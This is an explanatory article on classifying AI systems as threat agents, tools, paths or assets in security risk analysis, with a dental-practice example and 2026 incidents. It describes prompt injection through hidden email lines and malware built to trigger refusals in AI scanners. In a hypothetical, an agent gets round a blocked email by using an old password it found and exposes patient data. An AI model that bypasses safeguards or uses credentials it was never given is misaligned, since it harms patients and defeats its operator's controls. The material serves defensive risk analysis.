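# Classifying a Generative AI System as a Threat Agent in a Security Risk Analysis

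## What a threat agent is in a security risk analysis

A security risk analysis is a structured study of what could harm the things an organisation depends on, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Companies and public bodies use it to decide where to spend money on protection. It includes a list of threat agents, which are the people, groups and things that could cause the harm. The standard methods were designed for lists of human beings, accidents and natural events. Generative AI systems can now run software, send messages and choose their own steps towards a goal, and it is not obvious where they belong on the list.

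### Basic terms

A dental practice keeps its patient records on one computer at the front desk. The records are an asset, which Stølen's teaching slides on risk analysis, *The CORAS Method*, define as something that a party values and therefore needs to protect. The receptionist leaves the computer unlocked at lunch, which is a vulnerability. A threat event is what might happen as a result, such as somebody copying the records onto a memory stick. Likelihood is the chance of the event over a stated period, such as the next year. Impact is the size of the harm if it happens. In this case, patients lose their privacy and the practice may have to pay a fine. Risk combines likelihood and impact, so a frequent event that does little harm can rank below a rare one that does severe harm.

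This account leaves out who would copy the records. It might be a bored patient in the waiting room, a former employee with a grievance, or a burglar who only wanted the computer. That person is the threat agent, and what the practice should do depends on who it is. A screen lock stops the patient but not a former employee who remembers the password. The practice would need to encrypt the disk to protect the records from a burglar who takes the whole computer.

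The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for federal agencies, and many private companies follow it too. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (September 2012 revision) makes the same point with the example of a server. Hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure can all cause the same event, which is the server going offline. A spare server helps against the hardware fault but does little against the malicious administrator, who can switch off both servers.

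Analysts profile threat agents partly because, as NIST points out, knowing what an adversary wants and whom it targets leaves fewer threat events to consider. Unlike power failures, adversaries also react to defences. They may delay an attack, pick a less protected target, add resources or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. Casey, Koeberl and Vishik observed in *Defining Threat Agents* that most studies nevertheless concentrated on assets and vulnerabilities and left the agents out, although the right protective measures depend heavily on an attacker's intent and resources.

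Defining threat agents also has practical benefits. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) reports that colleagues at Intel understood words such as "spy" and "hacker" differently, and that the most publicized attackers drew a disproportionate share of the protection budget, which Casey called the "TV news effect". AI is an obvious candidate for the same distortion today. Intel responded with a set of ready-made agent definitions, which it estimated cut the time for one risk assessment by 30 percent. That estimate comes from a single project and doesn't show whether the assessment was more accurate.

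### How official definitions treat software

"Threat agent", "threat source" and "threat actor" mean nearly the same thing. Intel uses "threat agent", while NIST prefers "threat source", which fits floods and power cuts better. "Threat actor" is common in reports about hacking and usually suggests a person or group that acts on purpose.

NIST's online glossary gives several definitions of *threat source*, and two of them lead to different results for software. FIPS 200, a federal standard on minimum security requirements, defines it as the "intent and method" behind a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability, or as a situation and method that could trigger one by accident. The glossary lists "threat agent" as a synonym under this definition. NISTIR 8286, a report on integrating cybersecurity into an organisation's overall risk management, defines a threat source as either a "malicious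 person with harmful intent" or a situation that was unintended or unavoidable, such as an equipment fault, a human mistake or a natural disaster.

The FIPS 200 wording does not mention a person. An AI system could fall under its first half if the analyst is willing to attribute intent to software, and under its second half if not. Under the NISTIR 8286 wording, an AI system cannot count as a malicious person, so the analyst has to record even a skilful break-in to a database as an unintended situation, alongside floods and disk failures. Two analysts with the same facts could therefore classify the same system differently because they started from different documents. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), the revised edition of NISTIR 8286, keeps the person-only wording almost unchanged. It was published in December 2025, when companies were already deploying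 AI agents.

### What analysts rate for each kind of source

NIST's 2012 guide repeats the "intent and method" definition in its glossary, but its taxonomy is narrower. The taxonomy has four kinds of threat source, and the deliberate kind includes only people and their organisations.

| Kind of source | What it covers | Examples | What the analyst rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit the organisation's dependence on computers | Outsider, insider, competitor, supplier, nation-state | Capability, intent, targeting |
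| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | Ordinary user, administrator | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions outside the expected range | Storage, power supply, operating system | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure that the organisation cannot control | Fire, flood, telecommunications outage | Range of effects |

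Each rating has five levels, from very low to very high. Capability covers an adversary's expertise, resources and opportunities. Targeting ranges from an adversary that may have no particular victim in mind to one that studies a single organisation, down to specific employees and suppliers, and pursues it persistently. Intent ranges from defacing or disrupting computers to destroying a core part of the organisation's work, and also covers how much the adversary worries about detection. For the non-adversarial kinds, the analyst rates only how far the damage would spread, from few if any of the organisation's computing resources to almost all of them.

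NIST's intent scale has no level for a capable agent that intends no harm. Even at "very low", the adversary seeks to usurp, disrupt or deface something. The analyst chooses the kind of threat source first, and that choice determines which characteristics apply. If the analyst classifies an AI system as software, which is a structural source, the record includes the spread of the damage but not the system's skill or what it was trying to do. If the analyst classifies it as adversarial, the record must include a hostile intent. The choice also affects likelihood, which NIST bases on intent, capability and targeting for adversaries and on past evidence and other data for all other sources.

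NIST offers the taxonomy as an example that organisations may adapt, so an analyst can add a fifth kind, but NIST's newer guidance gives little help with that. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) contains a sample threat table in which insiders and outsiders act accidentally or intentionally, while the motivation for "software defects" is given as "n/a". The same report describes OCTAVE Allegro, a method from Carnegie Mellon University that groups malicious code such as viruses with hardware and software defects under technical problems. A virus has an author with a motive, but classifying the virus as a technical problem does no harm as long as the analyst lists the author elsewhere.

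### Human archetypes and non-human threats

Intel's Threat Agent Library describes people in much more detail. Work on it began in 2005, and nearly two dozen specialists contributed, from backgrounds including corporate IT, law enforcement and government security agencies. Casey counts 22 archetypes, though the paper's tables list 21. They range from the government spy and the "mobster" to the untrained employee. All are human, and each has a unique combination of values on eight attributes.

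| Attribute | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the agent sets out to harm or misuse assets | Hostile, non-hostile |
| Access | Where the agent starts from | Internal, external |
| Outcome | The main goal, or the unintended result | Theft, business advantage, technical advantage, damage, embarrassment |
| Limits | How far the agent will go | Code of conduct, the law, minor law-breaking, major law-breaking |
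| Resources | The level at which the agent works | Individual, club, contest, team, organisation, government |
| Skill | Training and expertise | None, minimal, operational, adept |
| Objective | What the agent does to the asset | Copy, destroy, injure, take, don't care |
| Visibility | How much the agent hides | Overt, covert, clandestine, don't care |

Three of the archetypes are non-hostile. The untrained employee misuses a system without knowing it. The information partner is an outside party that protects shared material poorly. The reckless employee knowingly bypasses safeguards to save time but intends no harm. Intel profiles all three on the same eight attributes as the spies and thieves, including skill and access, so a harmless motive does not exclude anyone from the list.

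The reckless employee is hard to classify even with human-centred methods. Casey defines non-hostile agents as friendly ones that cause harm accidentally or by mistake, but this employee bypasses the safeguard on purpose. The employee doesn't fit well into NIST's taxonomy either, because a deliberate shortcut is not an error and the employee is not trying to exploit the organisation.

Casey also strongly recommended that risk managers start from the attributes and only then look for a matching archetype, because names bring preconceptions. That advice applies to the label "AI" at least as well as to "hacker". The library has no entry for software. Some Intel departments added a category for fires, floods and pandemics, and the paper mentions no other non-human additions.

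Other methods from the same period did include non-human agents. CORAS, which grew out of an EU-funded research project, is a method in which users, designers and managers brainstorm together and draw diagrams, in its own graphical language, to show how threats lead to harm. A "threat" in CORAS is close to Intel's "threat agent", but Stølen defines it as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, without mentioning people. *Structured Semantics for the CORAS Security Risk Modelling Language* (Dahl, Hogganvik and Stølen, 2007) distinguishes deliberate, accidental and non-human threats, but its rules for reading a diagram treat all three identically. Any of them can "exploit" a vulnerability and "initiate" a chain of events. In the paper's worked example, the non-human threat is the company's IT infrastructure, which exploits the vulnerability "hardware failure" to initiate a server crash.

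Stølen's slides have an example closer to AI. A computer virus, labelled as a non-human threat, infects a server whose virus protection is out of date. The virus may bring the server down. It may also open a back door, which a hacker, shown in the diagram as a separate threat, may then use to get in. An analyst could add an AI system to such a diagram within the existing rules, but the diagram would contain little information about it, because a threat in the CORAS language has only a name and a type. There is no field for skill, access or aim. "Deliberate" and "non-human" are also separate types, so the analyst would have to choose between them for a non-human threat that pursues a goal.

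### Generative AI systems and AI agents

A generative AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and uses them to produce new material on request. Its developers train it on examples and then test what it does, rather than writing a rule for each answer. The system also includes the model's instructions, tools and permissions. A risk analysis should classify the whole system, because the same model may need quite different entries depending on the tools it has. Without tools it can only produce text for somebody to read, but with an email account and a database password it can act.

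An AI agent is an AI system that works in a loop. (The word "agent" here does not imply a threat.) Suppose the dental practice installs one to fill cancelled appointments. The model reads the goal and picks an action, such as searching the calendar. A tool runs the search and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next action, until the agent fills the slot or stops without filling it. No programmer wrote that sequence of steps, and if one approach fails, the agent can try another. The operator, here the practice, sets the task and grants access but does not choose each step.

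This way of working gives outsiders a new means of interfering. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish between them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, document or message, which the AI system then follows. An email to the practice might contain a line, invisible to the receptionist, that tells the agent to forward the day's records. *SoK* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents, lists as one adversary a "malicious content provider", who controls data that an agent reads and need not be a user of the system. The harm can also come later. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes a malicious document that first redirects an agent's reasoning, then persists in its stored memory and eventually triggers an unauthorised action.

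A prompt injection has at least a hostile human behind it to put on the list, but misalignment may not. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or operator wants, and it can arise in training without anyone intending it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the result an "agentic insider threat", by analogy with the human insider, who already has legitimate access. According to the survey, taxonomies that sort threats by type systematically misclassify this one because it has no external adversary. That criticism applies well to NIST's four kinds of threat source. The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect such a system, which goes too far. This is true only by definition, because the survey defines the threat as one that behaves correctly under test. A real misaligned system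 might well fail such a test.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that organisations model AI as an attacker that a human or another AI system directs against the infrastructure hosting it. It notes that most of that work would also be useful if a model began to attack with nobody directing it. It describes AI agents as a mixture of insider and outsider, which makes them harder to defend against than either. Profiles written for people usually assume one or the other, and Intel's access attribute has only those two values.

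Suppose the practice's email tool blocks a message to two hundred patients at once. The agent searches the computer, finds the password for an old account in a forgotten file, and sends the message from that account, with every patient's address visible to all the others. It has bypassed a safeguard, used a credential that nobody gave it and exposed private data. It adapted to a defence as a person can, much as NIST expects of an adversary, but it was trying to fill appointments and need not have intended any harm. This combination makes such a system hard for an analyst to classify. Intel's reckless employee is the nearest match, except that the agent is not a person. The agent has no natural place in NIST's taxonomy, because it did not seek to exploit the practice, it was not a human being making a mistake, and no part of the software broke down.

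## Deciding whether an AI system is the threat agent, the tool or the way in

The dental practice's scheduling agent exposed every patient's address while trying to fill appointments. It could also have exposed them because a stranger hid an instruction in an email, or because a dishonest receptionist asked it for a list to sell. Each case has a different threat agent, so the analyst decides what part the AI system plays in each scenario before rating anything.

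### The four roles

An AI system can be an asset, a tool, a path or a threat agent.

An asset is something the organisation has to protect. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google's incident response unit, Mandiant, handled several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers took companies' models, source code and prompts. One healthcare victim lost drug research and a model to a group that threatened to publish both. Attackers also steal the computing power that AI needs. In April, one attacker used an exposed access token to start high-performance processors at the victim's expense.

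An AI system is a tool when an attacker runs it for the attacker's own purposes, wherever it is located. Google suspects a group linked to China of installing open-weight models, which anyone can download, in cloud environments the group had broken into. This would hide the group's prompts from commercial AI providers. Such models are the attacker's tools even though they run on the victim's computers.

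A path is an AI system that belongs to the victim or a supplier and lets the attacker in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes how the criminal group TeamPCP doctored the descriptions of open-source software packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones to developers. An attacker can also get past a defensive AI system. SiliconANGLE reported that some malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that an AI security scanner would refuse to process the file and miss the malicious code.

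An AI system is a threat agent when it takes the harmful step without a hostile human directing it. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) divides the field in a similar way, into AI as a weapon, AI as a target, and the risk from agents that carry out real-world actions. The second group combines the asset and path roles, which a risk analysis should keep apart because they need different protection. Encrypting a model's files makes them harder to steal but doesn't protect against an instruction hidden in an email that the model reads.

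### Three questions for choosing a role

Three questions separate the tool, the path and the threat agent:

1. Who chose the goal?
2. Who chose the harmful step?
3. Would the harm still occur with no hostile human involved?

The harmful step is the action that led directly to the harm, which in the practice's case was sending the message from the old account. An AI system "chose" a step if no person had specified it and the system selected it from several possible steps in pursuit of a task. The analyst can't settle whether software has a will, and this definition doesn't require it. The evidence is in the instructions, configuration files and logs. If a script fixed the step in advance, the script's author chose it. If the calendar program crashed and lost a day's bookings, nobody chose anything, and the entry belongs with NIST's structural failures.

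For the third question, the analyst considers the same case without the hostile person, keeping everything else the same, including the task, the tools and the access. Sometimes this can be tested. The practice could delete the hidden line from the email and give a copy of the agent the same inbox. It should run the copy several times, because a model may act differently from one run to the next. The question covers the system's whole history, so a person who sabotaged the model during training counts as involved even if the harm comes a year later.

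| Who chose the goal | Who chose the harmful step | Harm without a hostile human? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Attacker | No | Attacker as threat agent, AI system as tool |
| Attacker | Attacker's AI system | No | Attacker as threat agent, AI system as tool, with a note of the steps it chose |
| Honest operator | Attacker, acting through the operator's AI system | No | Attacker as threat agent, AI system as path |
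| Honest operator | Honest operator, by mistake | Yes | The person, as an accidental source |
| Honest operator | Operator's AI system | Yes | AI system as threat agent |
| AI system, through misalignment | AI system | Yes | AI system as threat agent |

An attacker can be an insider, so the dishonest receptionist belongs in the first row, even though the agent belongs to the practice. The table leaves out the asset role because that role depends on what is harmed, not who caused the harm, so the analyst considers it separately.

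When the first two questions have different answers, the third decides. Suppose the hidden line in the email asks only for tomorrow's appointment list. The email tool blocks the outgoing message, so the agent finds the old password and sends the list from the old account. The attacker chose the goal, but the agent chose the step, since the attacker didn't know the account existed. The list would not have been sent without the email, so the attacker is the threat agent and the AI system is the path. The entry should still mention the password, because a defence based only on the attacker's request would not cover it.

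### Google's reports on attacks by AI agents

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, described an attack in which software made many of the decisions. Google's analysts had found an exposed server that held exploit_agent, a system of AI agents connected to several models.

When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the code before and after to see what was wrong, and many users will not have installed the patch yet. The system, exploit_agent, makes this comparison continuously for popular web applications. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit (a program that uses the flaw) and runs it automatically.

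Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. Google's own claim is narrower. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google had for the first time seen attackers leave both finding and exploiting flaws entirely to software. That claim covers the break-in, but somebody still had to set up the server and pay for or steal access to the models.

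A Russian comment in one configuration file offers a little evidence about that person. It labelled the keys for the AI models as being for "auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, adds that a comment contained an instruction for whoever was setting up the system to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That instruction was addressed to a human being, whether a programmer or an AI coding assistant wrote it.

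A person therefore chose the goal and probably the victims, since the data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The software selected which flaw to attack and how. None of it would have happened without the operator, so exploit_agent was a tool. Google's analysts identified the actor as Russian-speaking hackers but, as Otto notes, did not name a group or a state. The attribution rests on the comments in Russian, which are evidence of the operator's language but not of nationality or employer, and an attacker can fake the language. An analyst should record no more than "Unidentified operator, probably Russian-speaking".

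The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't establish how much exploit_agent achieved. Some of the data may have come from using scripts on the same server for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give an attacker remote control of a website.

Google's September report described a case in which the attacker left less to the software. A suspected criminal motivated by money broke into an organisation's cloud and assembled a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for scanning other organisations' systems and collecting login details. The agents managed the scans, fixed errors and switched between internet addresses without help. In under six hours they compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the breached organisation's own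 addresses.

| | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| What the person did | Broke into the cloud, set the goal, supplied playbooks | Set up the system and supplied keys, and probably picked the kind of victim |
| What the AI system chose | How to manage scans and get round errors | Which flaw to attack and how to exploit it |
| Would it have happened with no hostile human? | No | No |
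| Role of the AI system | Tool | Tool |

The AI system in the November case chose more of the important steps, but its role is the same. SiliconANGLE reported that, as of September, Google had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. CyberInsider reported more narrowly that Google had not seen attackers automate the whole process for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. That narrower claim doesn't cover exploit_agent, which works from published patches. Google expects attackers to find patched flaws a more efficient target than zero-days.

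The analyst should still record how much the software decided on its own, because this affects how quickly an attack arrives. For example, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print servers within a day of disclosure, according to Riley. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on language models for its exploits hit hundreds of organisations. Not every AI-written exploit is dangerous, however. The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, against a monthly average of eight in 2025, but the count alone can't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

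Some of the software used in these attacks also has legitimate uses. ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI are open-source systems for penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to break into its own computers and report what they find. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. An attacker used CAIRN during a break-in at a US aerospace organisation. An analyst can't assign a product such as ARTEX one role that fits every case. A hospital that hires testers who use ARTEX may need one entry for a criminal who runs it against the hospital and another for the chance that the testers' copy acts on systems outside the agreed test.

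### The Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on the exchange's investigation.

- **June:** an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the software that holds the currency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team.
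- **September:** another software engineer interviewed for a job at a company that didn't exist, met its supposed chief executive online and downloaded malicious code.
- **20 October:** the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- **29 October:** they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft. The first 233 million units of the currency XRP left in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began.

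The attackers chose the goal, and nothing suggests that Binance's AI tool would have taken over two developers' systems without them, so the AI tool was not the threat agent. Although the attackers used it, it counts as the way in rather than their tool because Binance could have restricted it or switched it off before October. Binance had no such power over software on the attackers' computers.

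Reuters does not make clear how the attackers controlled the AI tool. They may have used it through the engineer's account, or they may have fed it hidden instructions. The tool was a path for the attack in both cases, but limits on what one engineer's account can do would help more against misuse of the account, while controls on what the tool reads would help more against hidden instructions.

Binance's early account of the theft, the *Security Incident Update* published on 30 October, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop, which gave the attacker access to a part of the system that could submit withdrawals. The AI tool's involvement was not reported until four days later. An analyst who wrote up the incident on the first day would have given AI no role, so entries based on recent incidents should be dated and reviewed later.

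### Whether to name a human every time

An analyst could object to the last two rows of the decision table, where the AI system is the threat agent. Every AI system has a developer and an operator, so the analyst could always name a human instead, and there are good reasons to do so.

One reason to name a person in the record is to keep someone responsible. Software can't pay compensation or lose its job, and a company whose AI agent has done damage may be glad to blame the agent. If the record names no person, nobody has the task of preventing a repeat.

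Naming a human also helps with attribution, or finding out who was behind an attack. An analyst who recorded only exploit_agent as the threat agent would have missed the operator, who can rebuild it on another server. When Google found a group linked to China trying to use Gemini, Google's AI model, to design an automated break-in system, it disabled the assets involved, and the group got no further than the attempt. Sanctions also depend on attribution, because a government can freeze the funds of a person or an organisation but a program has no funds to freeze. The FBI blamed a North Korean group for the Binance theft, which gives governments somebody to act against, though North Korea rejects the accusation.

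Attribution is becoming harder. As Zhang and colleagues point out, an attacker can run a downloaded model with no account, access key or log at an AI provider. An unidentified attacker is still the threat agent, so analysts should enter "unidentified person" rather than list the AI system merely because they failed to find anyone behind it.

However, the agent took some harmful steps that no human chose. The manager of the dental practice asked for full appointment slots, and the model's developer built a general-purpose product. Neither told the agent to look for an old password. To list the manager as an adversary, the analyst would have to invent a hostile intent. The capability rating would also be wrong, since the manager may not know how to search a disk for passwords. The practice might then run background checks on its staff instead of deleting the file that contained the password.

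The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want to use the same field for two different facts, where the harm starts and who has to answer for it. A building's safety file can list the boiler as a hazard and name the engineer who maintains it, without implying that the engineer is dangerous or that the boiler is to blame. A risk analysis can likewise have one field for the threat agent, which may be software, and another for the accountable person, which must always be filled in. Legal liability is a separate matter. No form can prevent a company from quoting only the threat agent field to the press.

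### Shared record formats and catalogues

Organisations also exchange records of attacks, and the common formats and catalogues give analysts little room for an AI system as a threat agent.

STIX is a format for exchanging information about threats, maintained by the standards body OASIS. Version 2.1, from 2021, has separate objects for threat actors, tools and malware. A threat actor is a person, group or organisation with malicious intent. A tool is legitimate software that attackers also use, and malware is software made to do harm. An analyst recording Google's November case would create a threat actor object for the unidentified operator and link it by "uses" to a malware object for exploit_agent. PentAGI would be a tool because it has honest users.

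The practice's scheduling agent fits none of the three. It isn't a person, nobody wrote it to do harm and no attacker used it. STIX's identity object can represent a computer system, but it lacks the threat actor object's fields for sophistication, resources and motivation.

OASIS's *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting* (2016) is an exchange on the STIX developers' mailing list in which Casey offered Intel's library of human archetypes, which by then had 23 entries, and a list of ten motivations. Another participant replied that "threat agent" was a broader concept than "threat actor" because it also included acts of God, and that it would make the format useful to more kinds of organisation. STIX 2.1 has a list of motivations very close to Intel's, including "accidental", but its threat actors are still people and groups.

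MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains two catalogues of attack techniques. ATT&CK describes how attackers behave, with separate entries for groups and for the software they use. It lists AI among the capabilities an attacker can obtain, which puts AI in the tool role. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and model theft, so it suits the path and asset roles. Both catalogues are built around an attacker, so an analyst recording an AI agent that acted without one can at most use their names for the agent's techniques.

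VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents that grew out of Verizon's research on data breaches, divides actors into external, internal and partner. The external category includes nature and chance, so an actor doesn't have to be human. But the categories are based on the actor's relationship to the organisation, which makes the scheduling agent hard to classify. It worked inside the practice with access that the practice had granted, so "internal" is the closest match, though that category was meant for employees and other staff. An analyst who uses it should record in the notes that the actor was software. Otherwise, anyone who later counts the records will attribute the incident to a dishonest or careless employee.

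OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, comes closest to recognising the fourth role. Its December 2025 list of the ten main risks for AI agents has an entry for rogue agents, which are agents that depart from their intended function or exceed their authority. The entry includes both agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that go wrong by themselves. This grouping is useful for a checklist, but an analyst has to separate the two cases with the third question, because a compromised agent is a path and the analyst still has to look for the attacker.

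It is easier to decide the role first, write it down in ordinary words and then translate the entry into whichever format a partner or regulator needs. An analyst who starts from the format is likely to choose the role based on which object has the right fields.

### Listing a system that has several roles

The same AI system can have all four roles in one analysis. The safest way to list it is to give each row of the register to a scenario, meaning one threat agent causing one event, and to put the role of the AI system in a column. The dental practice's register might begin like this:

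| Scenario | Threat agent | Role of the scheduling agent | Accountable person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in an email makes the agent forward the day's records | Outside attacker | Path | Practice manager |
| The agent uses an old password to get round the limit on emails | Scheduling agent | Threat agent | Practice manager |
| A receptionist has the agent compile patients' details for sale | Receptionist | Tool | Practice owner |
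| A thief copies the agent's stored memory, which contains patients' details | Outside attacker | Asset | IT contractor |

An analyst who lists attackers and AI risks separately can count the same risk twice. Suppose the manager estimates the chance of the email attack at 4 percent a year and enters it under "hackers". A colleague who has read about prompt injection then enters "AI agent leaks records", also at 4 percent, with the same kind of email in mind. The register now lists the same risk twice, and anyone who adds up the rows will expect twice as many leaks. To catch this, the analyst can imagine a single incident and check whether it would belong in both rows. If it would, the analyst should merge them.

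If the hidden line makes the agent forward its own stored memory, the agent is both the path and the asset. The event still takes up one row, with both roles in the role column.

Rows that share only the resulting harm should stay separate. The email attack and the misuse of the old password can both expose patients' addresses, but each can happen without the other. A filter for suspicious emails would reduce only the first risk. Deleting the forgotten password file would prevent the second and close the route that a hijacked agent might take when the email tool blocks it. The practice should count the work of deleting the file once, and the benefit in both rows.

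## Rating an AI system's capability and access

After giving an AI system a role in each scenario, the analyst rates how much harm it could do based on its capability, meaning the skill and resources it can bring to a harmful act, and its access, meaning the accounts, data and machines it can reach. Both matter even when the system isn't the threat agent. An attacker who runs an AI system gains its skill, and one who hijacks an organisation's own system also gains its permissions.

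A rating that is too low can remove a risk from the analysis. NIST allows organisations to drop a threat event if they have identified no adversary capable of causing it. Nobody then estimates the event's likelihood or pays for a defence against it.

### The NIST and Intel scales

NIST combines expertise, resources and opportunities in a single capability rating, with an optional score out of 100.

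| Level | Score | Expertise and resources | Attacks the adversary can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–4 | Very limited | Very limited opportunities for one successful attack |
| Low | 5–20 | Limited | Limited opportunities for one successful attack |
| Moderate | 21–79 | Moderate | Several successful attacks |
| High | 80–95 | Sophisticated expertise, significant resources | Several coordinated attacks |
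| Very high | 96–100 | Very sophisticated expertise, ample resources | Several continuous and coordinated attacks, for which the adversary can create its own opportunities |

The moderate level covers more than half of the scale, so two systems with very different skills can receive the same label.

Intel's library rates skill and resources separately. Casey defines four levels of skill. A threat agent with no skill can cause random disruption but has no training for a targeted attack. An agent with minimal skill can copy existing techniques. An operational agent understands the underlying technology and can create new attacks in a narrow field. An adept agent is an expert who can use existing attacks and create new ones.

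The resource levels describe the kind of group a threat agent works in, and each implies a minimum skill.

| Resource level | What it means | Minimum skill |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person acting alone with average means | None |
| Club | Volunteers who exchange tips over a long period | Minimal |
| Contest | A short-lived, perhaps anonymous group that breaks up after reaching one goal | Operational |
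| Team | A formal group with a leader and a specific goal | Operational |
| Organisation | A larger and better-resourced body, typically a company | Adept |
| Government | A public body with very large resources | Adept |

### Where current AI systems fall on the scales

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides some of the best evidence of models' skill. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company. AISI planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but not in this one.

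AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

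On Intel's scale, a system that only ran existing tools would have minimal skill. Building new tools and finding an unplanned way into a defended network takes adept skill. Results from real software also support an adept rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that the model found several zero-days, including some in widely used software and mobile devices.

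The relevant threshold on OpenAI's own scale is "Critical". A model reaches it if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at its launch in November 2026, and AISI considered that its results supported the rating. The threshold corresponds to the top of NIST's scale for expertise, but it doesn't cover money or access.

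The table below therefore gives NIST's three components separately. The ratings are judgements, and an analyst with better evidence about a particular system should change them.

| AI system | Expertise | Resources | Opportunities | Intel skill | Intel resource level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, run by one person | Very high | Low | Depend on the target | Adept | Individual |
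| A leading open-weight model, run by one person | High | Low | Depend on the target | Adept | Individual |
| The dental practice's scheduling agent, if its supplier uses a comparable model | High | Very low | Depend on what it can reach from the front desk | Adept | Individual |

NIST asks for one value, and averaging the scores would give a poor one. Suppose an analyst scores the first system at 98 for expertise, 10 for resources and 50 for opportunities. The average is 53, which is "moderate". A criminal group with middling skill, money and opportunities could receive the same score, but the group might give up on a network that the AI system could enter.

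A better approach is to consider what the scenario requires and which component would limit the attacker first. Low resources don't limit an attacker when a break-in costs $168, so the rating should be based on expertise. If the scenario requires somebody to enter the building and steal a computer, the AI system's skill with software hardly matters.

### Problems with applying human scales to AI

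Intel's resource levels imply that an organisation has expert skill, but an expert attacker may be an individual working alone. Assuming that every expert had an organisation behind them was a useful shortcut when experts were scarce and expensive. A dental practice, for example, could reasonably argue that no skilled team would spend weeks on its front-desk computer. That argument is much weaker if one person can get expert work cheaply. Casey's scale already allows for an adept individual, since its skill levels are minimums, so the analyst can use it unchanged as long as they don't infer an organisation from expert skill.

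An AI system's skill also varies more between tasks than a single grade can show. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model was far ahead in offensive security but came third on an index of coding agents and last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many subjects. A person with a similar record in security would probably also be a strong programmer. The analyst should therefore rate the system on the tasks in the scenario. For the practice's agent, these might include searching files, recognising a password and writing a believable email, none of which requires the skill to break into a hardened network.

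A third difficulty is that an operator can run many copies of an AI system at once. At the median price in AISI's test, attacking 100 similar networks would cost about $17,000. If the operator started all the attacks together and they went as they did in the test, about half would succeed within 16 hours. This looks like the work of Intel's "team" or "organisation", but the operator doesn't have to recruit, train or trust anyone, and can stop all the copies after a day. However, 100 copies of one model are less varied than 100 specialists, so they may all overlook the same thing, and a defence that stops one may stop many others. The number of copies belongs in the record as a separate figure, along with the spending limit.

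An AI system's capability can change with an update, so its rating can change faster than a person's usually does. In April 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the model, still under the same name, had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second cyber range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

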